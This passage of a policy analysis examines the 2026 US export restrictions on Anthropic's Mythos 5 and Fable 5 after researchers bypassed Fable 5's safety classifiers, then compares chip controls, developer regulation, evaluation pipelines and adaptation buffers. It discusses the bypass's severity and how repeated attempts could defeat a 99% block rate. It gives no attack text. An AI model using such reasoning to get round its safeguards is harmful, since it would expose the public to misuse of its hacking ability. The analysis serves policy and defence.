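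Lutnick controlled the models by name, so Anthropic knew at once which products the order covered. But other developers could not tell from the names whether their own models might be next, and Anthropic could not tell from them what it would have to change.

Measuring the weights could not have supplied the missing criterion, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. They have the same training compute and, with all safeguards off, the same hacking ability. On 26 June officials released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and kept Fable 5 under control. This makes sense if the danger depends on who can use the model. The government had approved each organisation that received Mythos 5, while anybody could open an account and use Fable 5, so preventing misuse of Fable 5 depended more on its safeguards.

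Four days later Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 as well. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier and made its commitments to the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a post on X in which Lutnick referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He evidently assessed the product as Anthropic offered it, including the safeguards and the company's conduct.

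The missile regime, by contrast, ignores operational limits when it calculates a missile's range, because a buyer can remove them. The same rule is right for an open-weight model, whose users can train its refusals away. It is too strict for a closed model, because the classifiers run on the developer's servers, where customers have no access to them. But once officials take safeguards into account, the hazard can change overnight, rising when somebody finds a bypass and falling when the developer fixes it.

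Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how serious this bypass was. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack on one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the attack, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

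These claims address different questions. Anthropic's comparison is close to decisive on what the bypass had already given an attacker, who could have got the same help from a model that nobody had restricted. It proves much less about whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold against a more determined attempt, because Fable 5 has exceptional hacking ability behind its safeguards and Claude Haiku 4.5 does not. A published criterion would have had to specify which question mattered.

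Anthropic said it deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A minor bypass gets only those requests through, a more serious one unlocks a specific harmful task, and a "universal" one unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic classed every reported bypass of Fable 5 as minor and said nobody had found a universal one. It also said that researchers at CAISI, Commerce's own AI testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. But the company was judging its own product, and the government did not publish the evaluation that led it to the opposite conclusion on 12 June.

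Anthropic accepted that the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a bypass. It proposed to score each one on four points:

1. how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
2. how many different attacks it helps with;
3. how much work it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
4. how easily other people can find the technique.

This would have been useful in June, since the first point is directly about the comparison with other models. But the proposal does not set the score at which a government should act, and companies with products to sell would write the scale.

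A simple block rate would be more exact but less informative. Anthropic said its new classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through independently, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might detect the repeated attempts. The 99% figure also covers only the reported technique, and an attacker could look for another.

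### The case for speed and discretion

Anthropic had released a model that was very capable at hacking, and officials believed that its main protection could be bypassed. A rule with public comment takes months at best, and the United States took more than eight years to bring the "intrusion software" entries into force. An is-informed letter takes effect on receipt, and officials can send one without publishing details that might help attackers repeat the bypass.

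Discretion also let the government loosen the order quickly. Lutnick could approve named organisations after two weeks and lift the remaining restrictions when the safeguards improved, without amending a regulation each time. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to future models. Executive Order 14409 had created a voluntary route for early testing only ten days before the letter. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

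Critics objected first to the lack of notice. Anthropic said the order letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and the order took effect on a Friday evening, leaving no time to build a nationality check. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, whether the company had had a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would end the restriction.

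They also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel over military uses of its models, in which the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the blacklisting unlawful in August. The quarrel does not prove that the export order had the same motive. But without a published criterion, the government could not show that it would have treated another company the same way.

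Members of both parties also complained that policy was unpredictable. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, criticised the use of private letters to make policy, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

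Anthropic also warned that a rule allowing a recall over any narrow bypass would stop all new releases by every leading developer, because no company can make a model completely resistant to bypasses. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise argues that demanding perfect safeguards may be incompatible with useful frontier models. Nobody in the government publicly proposed such a rule, but developers had only this case to go on, and its facts were consistent with one.

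The argument from urgency is persuasive for the first few days but much weaker for the following two weeks, when officials were meeting Anthropic almost daily and could have published what they wanted fixed without describing the bypass. Urgency also doesn't explain why the order covered the whole world. Section 744.22 names the countries of concern, and an order limited to them might have let Anthropic block users by location. Some users in those countries would have disguised their location, but most customers, and AISI, would have kept their access.

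### What a temporary list entry could say

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method for the future. Once BIS has identified the technical parameters of the models that worry it, it could publish them in the 0Y521 series of temporary entries, which it used for geospatial AI software in 2020. Every developer could then see which thresholds concern the government.

The procedure suits AI in some ways. It is quick, and its one-year expiry helps when a threshold may be obsolete by then. Because the series exempts Canada, Legion's developers could have gone on working. But the suggestion assumes that the parameters have already been identified, which is the hardest step.

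An entry that named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would amount to a public version of Lutnick's letter. It would notify customers, but it would give other developers no guidance and would not cover the next model. An entry based on training compute would be no better, because it would treat the two models identically, with or without the new classifier. BIS already had such an entry in June, ECCN 4E091, but it was not enforced and did not cover use through an app.

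BIS could instead set a level of hacking ability and measure it with the safeguards off. This would track the danger of stolen weights well, but it would have kept Fable 5 on the list after 30 June, when the government had decided that foreigners could use it. Measuring the ability with the safeguards on would fit that decision better, but a researcher's discovery could then make a product controlled within a day, and the developer might break the law before it heard about the discovery.

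The most promising version would combine two conditions. An entry might cover a model only if:

1. with its safeguards off, it can turn a stated share of a secret set of software flaws into working attacks; and
2. the developer offers it without stated protections, such as classifiers that outside testers have tried to defeat, monitoring for misuse, and a deadline for repairing reported bypasses.

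If both models had met the first condition, Fable 5 could still have stayed off the list, provided its protections met the standard. The Amazon report would then have triggered a deadline for repairs instead of a worldwide shutdown. Mythos 5 would have needed a licence, which BIS could have granted for approved organisations. This is close to the outcome the government and Anthropic reached on 1 July. The security requirements attached to ECCN 4E091 offer a precedent for the second condition.

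The first condition still needs a number, and exporters could not use the National Security Agency's because it is classified. An inspector can check the second condition because it describes what a developer does, but a developer could install every required protection badly. Somebody would have to judge whether the protections are good enough, and in June Anthropic and Commerce could not agree on that even about a single bypass.

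The entry would also do little about open weights, because of the usual exemption for published material.

A list entry would also leave the dispute about remote access unresolved. BIS would have to classify the model as either software or technology. The 2014 opinion implies that using software on an American server is not an export. If BIS chose technology, Commerce would still have to show that answering a question releases that technology. Unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act or BIS successfully changes its interpretation, the entry would restrict only the transfer of weights, which Anthropic was not sending to its customers.

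## Controlling chips, developers or a sequence of tests instead

A list entry for models like Mythos 5 would need a number that officials don't yet have. Governments could control chips instead, since engineers can measure a chip's speed in a laboratory and training a leading model takes many thousands of chips. They could also place obligations on the companies that build models, or apply several crude tests one after another. Or they could accept that dangerous abilities will spread and use the time before then to prepare.

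### Chip parameters and the A800

ECCN 3A090 is the main US entry for AI chips. It rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

$M$ is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula includes a 2 because each step is two operations. Nvidia's A100 performs 156 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is $2 \times 156 \times 16 = 4{,}992$. A chip that performed twice as many steps a second on 8-bit numbers would have the same TPP.

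Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. The strictest paragraph of the entry covers any chip with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips.

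The first version of the entry, from October 2022, had no density test. It covered only chips that were about as fast as an A100 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the A100's speed, cut its data link to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link (gigabytes a second) | Met the 2022 parameters | Meets the 2023 parameters |
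|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

A slower link matters because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, but engineers can partly work around it. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3, which outscored Llama 3.1 405B, on 2,048 H800s.

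BIS dropped the link condition in a rule that took effect in November 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the rule also required exporters to notify the government about certain chips just below the control limits, and exempted chips for consumer products. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just under the new limits. A lower tier of the entry starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 is slow at training, but its very fast memory suits it to running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and extended the requirement to any chip with the same memory or link speed.

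Chip parameters are easy to define in advance and to measure. A January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory to confirm the technical capabilities of every shipment of certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The parameters are less robust, since Nvidia twice designed a product to stay under the limit. Still, BIS could see exactly what Nvidia had changed and write a new parameter in about a year. Officials could not do that with a model whose hacking ability came from some unknown mixture of its training data.

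### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing time in Malaysia or Singapore. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for chips also applies to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Crowell & Moring's *Advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered entities worldwide* (2026) explains. Chinese companies could still rent computing time in data centres that belonged to others.

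Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across sites that share work over a network. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to keep companies from using rented computing to get around limits on shipments.

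This avoids the legal problem in the June order against Anthropic. The licence requirement attaches to the chips, so Commerce did not have to argue that using a computer from abroad is an export. The requirement also applies to later changes of use. Morrison Foerster notes that a data centre owner who starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive may need a licence, even if the owner took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.

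The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), US-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporters report their shipments. The remote-access part of the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

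Twelve million TPP is the total for about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. The table shows how long some jobs would take on a cluster of that size.

| Job | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model at the old 4E091 line | $10^{26}$ | 11 years |
| Train DeepSeek-V3 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 4 months |
| Train a model with 100 billion active weights on 10 billion distilled tokens | $6 \times 10^{21}$ | 6 hours |
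| Run one 100-million-token hacking attempt on a model with 50 billion active weights | $10^{19}$ | 30 seconds |

The last figure is optimistic, because chips usually run further below their peak when a model is answering than when it is training. Even so, the threshold seriously hinders training a leading model on rented chips but barely hinders distilling or using one. A customer could also rent from several unconnected data centres, staying below the threshold at each. This works badly for training, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but well for thousands of separate hacking attempts.

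Like other catch-all controls, the rule depends on what the supplier knows, so a shell company could hide the real customer.

### Models that already exist

Chip controls limit what a developer can train next. Once a model has been trained, they only make it more expensive to run at scale. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a poor chokepoint for published weights because a small model runs on a gaming computer, and a buyer who needs a few dozen chips for a month is hard to tell from any other small business.

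Officials still have some control over the websites that host the model files and the cloud companies that run them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that their developers, like any others, should have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Such a duty can work before a model is published. Afterwards, a hosting site can delete its own copy, but not the copies people have downloaded.

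Chip limits also apply regardless of a model's purpose, slowing a Chinese hospital's diagnostic model as much as a hacking model of the same size. This matters less to officials who want to keep a general lead in AI, but Schiffer (2026) argues in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* that export controls can no longer determine who leads.

### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating AI developers as companies. A developer might be covered once its yearly spending on AI research, or on computing power, passed a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build the most powerful systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. American law has long regulated banks and insurers as companies, in part because their risky products change quickly.

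They mainly argue that properties of a single model have become bad triggers for regulation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. A rule that covered OpenAI as a company would have covered o1-mini regardless of its training compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a compute rule has to answer. Does a failed training run count? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? If a developer trains a small model using a more efficient design that an AI system discovered, should that system's compute count toward the small model's total? A yearly total avoids much of this, because nobody has to assign each operation to a particular model.

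A company-wide rule can also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an employee. Anthropic's threshold for automated research doesn't identify an item that an exporter could classify, but a regulator of developers could at least question the company about it.

This approach is weak because spending predicts danger even less reliably than training compute does. A start-up that spends $5 million distilling a capable hacking model would fall far below any threshold meant for the largest firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the most sophisticated general systems and leave room for other rules. But the cost of reaching a given ability falls every year, so more small firms can reach it.

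A developer could also use its accounting to stay below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave out large parts of their work, such as abandoned versions of a model. It recommends counting these, along with the teacher models used in distillation. An annual total removes some of these incentives but creates others, since a firm could rent its chips through an affiliate or record AI research as ordinary product development.

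Howell (2026) objects in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that developers cannot manage risk alone, and that managing it in the industries that use AI matters as much. This objection is strong for hacking, because hospitals and power companies decide how quickly they install security fixes, and no rule for developers changes that.

Lawfare reported in July 2026 that the executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organisation to supervise AI, whose rules would legally bind all leading developers. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that the body would write stifling rules. To address these concerns, Lawfare proposes putting it under a government agency and allowing appeals to federal court.

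Legislators have so far used company size to narrow a compute rule rather than replace it. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California does this with a $500 million revenue test, and an Illinois law and a draft federal law copy its definition. When New York adopted California's language in March 2026, it removed its own provision on distilled models. The strictest duties therefore apply only to models that exceed the compute threshold and come from a high-revenue company, which spares small firms but misses more of the small models that are hazardous.

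The largest gap in export control is foreign developers. The United States can order Anthropic to test a model, but has little power to make Moonshot do so. It can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts what others may export to that company. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies. Listing a company makes it harder for the company to buy American technology, but the models it has already published remain available.

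### Compute first, then evaluation

Officials could also follow Heim and Koessler's advice to use training compute only as a first filter and base a developer's further obligations on test results. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the AI policy publication *Transformer*, defends compute thresholds as the best tool for limiting the burden of regulation.

Suppose that a law has three parts:

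1. Anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations must have it evaluated before release.
2. Evaluators test it for hacking and for help with biological weapons, with its safeguards off.
3. If it crosses a capability threshold, the developer must keep the weights secure, check who uses the model, and get a licence before sending the weights abroad.

The first of three hypothetical models is a large translation model with no unusual dangerous ability. The second is a small model that a start-up has distilled from a stronger one, and it is very good at hacking. The third is a large assistant that passes its tests, but six months after release a user connects it to new tools and finds that it can take over company networks.

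| Invented model | Training compute | Compute filter | Evaluation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | Sends it for testing | Clears it | Correct, at the cost of a test |
| Distilled hacking model | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | Misses it | Never happens | Released without duties |
| Large assistant | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | Sends it for testing | Clears it | Released, and dangerous six months later |

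The translation model does much better than it would have under ECCN 4E091, when it would have needed a licence because of compute alone and regulators would have presumed refusal. But evaluators can make mistakes. If they run four independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.95^4$, about 19%. The developer therefore needs a way to challenge a result or ask for a second test.

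The evaluation would have worked on the distilled model, but no rule required anyone to run it. Counting the teacher's training compute would put the model over the threshold, but only if the start-up disclosed where its data came from, and a start-up that had broken the teacher's terms of use would have good reason to hide that. Officials could lower the threshold to $10^{24}$ and give the extra models a cheap automated test, keeping the expensive evaluation for those that score well. They could also test any model that somebody reports as dangerous, much as the European Commission can designate models below its compute threshold.

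The assistant is the hardest case because both steps worked as intended. A test before release cannot cover tools that nobody has built yet. If the weights are on the developer's servers, the developer can block the new use within hours, and the law could require a fresh evaluation whenever someone reports a serious new ability. If the developer published the weights, a fresh evaluation would only confirm the ability, because the developer can't block its use in downloaded copies.

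One partial remedy is to delay publication. If the developer had offered the assistant only through its own servers for the first six months, the discovery would have come before anyone could download the model. But users of open models would have to wait six months, and the delay would not reveal capabilities that people can find only by altering the weights. A licensing requirement for publication might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

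More generally, a sequence reduces over-inclusion and adds to under-inclusion. If the compute filter catches a share $s_1$ of hazardous models and the evaluation catches a share $s_2$ of those it tests, the sequence catches only a share $s_1 s_2$. Suppose the filter selects 40 of 100 harmless models and 7 of 10 hazardous ones, and the evaluators then flag 5% of the harmless models and 90% of the hazardous ones they test. The law would restrict 2 harmless models instead of 40, and about 6 hazardous ones instead of 7. That is a good trade, but even better evaluations would not catch the 3 hazardous models that the filter never selected.

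The compute filter would also need regular changes. LawAI, a legal think tank, accepts that policy needs some threshold and that any threshold will become obsolete. Maldonado wants Congress to have the government's AI testing centre develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

### Adaptation buffers

All of these methods eventually let something through. Toner argues in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should plan for that. The essay responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep models that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

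Toner separates two government goals that people often confuse. One is to watch or slow the most advanced developers, whatever their models can do. Chip controls are realistic for that because the largest training runs keep getting more expensive. The other is to prevent anyone from obtaining a model with one fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. That gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing a fixed ability falls.

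Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps shrinking. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. This hasn't happened with the missile and nuclear lists because the physical requirements they rely on have hardly changed.

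The alternative is to use what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a clear warning that an ability is coming and its wide spread:

$$B = t_{\text{spread}} - t_{\text{warning}}$$

A government can lengthen $B$ by delaying the spread or by getting the warning earlier. Keeping the most advanced models private for a while does the former, and so do chip controls. If chip controls cut a rival's computing power to a fraction $1/k$ of what it would have had, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ a year, the rival gets there later by

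$$\frac{\log k}{\log g}\ \text{years}$$

If the controls leave the rival with a quarter of the compute, the delay is about nine months when $g$ is 6, the estimate from Ho and colleagues, and six months when $g$ is 16, the median from MIRI. Distillation would shorten both delays. Even a control that only delayed the spread of an ability could be worth having if defenders used those months well.

Earlier warning comes from forecasts and from trials of how much models help people. In 2025 Toner thought this warning had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had written that its models were close to doing so. The Active Site trial that summer found that models had no large effect on novices' work in the laboratory, which suggests the warning came early enough to be useful.

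### How long the buffer lasts

When an ability first appears in closed models, the time open-weight models take to catch up is a rough guide to the time available to respond. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put this lag at 6 to 12 months. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel estimate that the best open models perform about 15% below closed ones, and they see the gap continuing to close. A percentage gap on benchmarks is hard to convert into months, and the lag in a particular field may be longer or shorter than the average.

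Results for hacking suggest a lag at the short end. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 17 in tests that the British and American institutes published in July. If the two tests used the same network and the same token budget, the lag was about five months. It might have been longer for Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps in April.

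Government limits on open-weight models or restraint by developers would lengthen the buffer. Uren reports that Washington and Beijing have both signalled plans to rein in these models, and Moonshot says it chose to hold back K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The buffer would not grow by much, though, if another developer published a similar model without the same restraint.

Toner suggests that in that time governments could help power companies, hospitals and other essential services prepare for coming attacks, pay for defensive tools built on the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. The suggested measures against biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and detecting outbreaks sooner. Toner is not a specialist in either field and offers these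 examples to give a rough idea of the scale of effort, not as recommendations.

Project Glasswing tries to use the buffer to defend against hacking, and gave defenders Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Finding flaws may take less time than fixing them and installing the fixes. Suppose a model finds a flaw in the first month, the software's maker needs three months to write and test a fix, and a hospital takes another six to install it. The hospital is then exposed until the tenth month, which is too late if attackers have a similar model after five months but soon enough if they need twelve. Money and staff would do the most good at the hospital, where none of the controls on models apply.

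Biology needs a longer buffer, because no country can develop a vaccine, build the factories and fill a stockpile in five months. Screening DNA orders is faster to set up, since a supplier can add it to an existing sales process, but it works only if nearly all suppliers do it.

Some people reply that defenders will always have better models than attackers, so the most advanced AI can protect against anything less advanced. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, and includes it in the strategy. A better model can find the flaws that a weaker one would exploit, but it can't make every company install the fix or shorten a clinical trial very much.

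Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together, and does not apply the argument to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. The argument fits worst when a new technique suddenly makes models people already have much better at hacking. The ability has already spread by the time anyone learns of it, so $t_{\text{warning}}$ is no earlier than $t_{\text{spread}}$ and the buffer is zero. The large assistant with published weights in the invented example is such a case, and the only defences ready in time would be those that somebody had built for other reasons.
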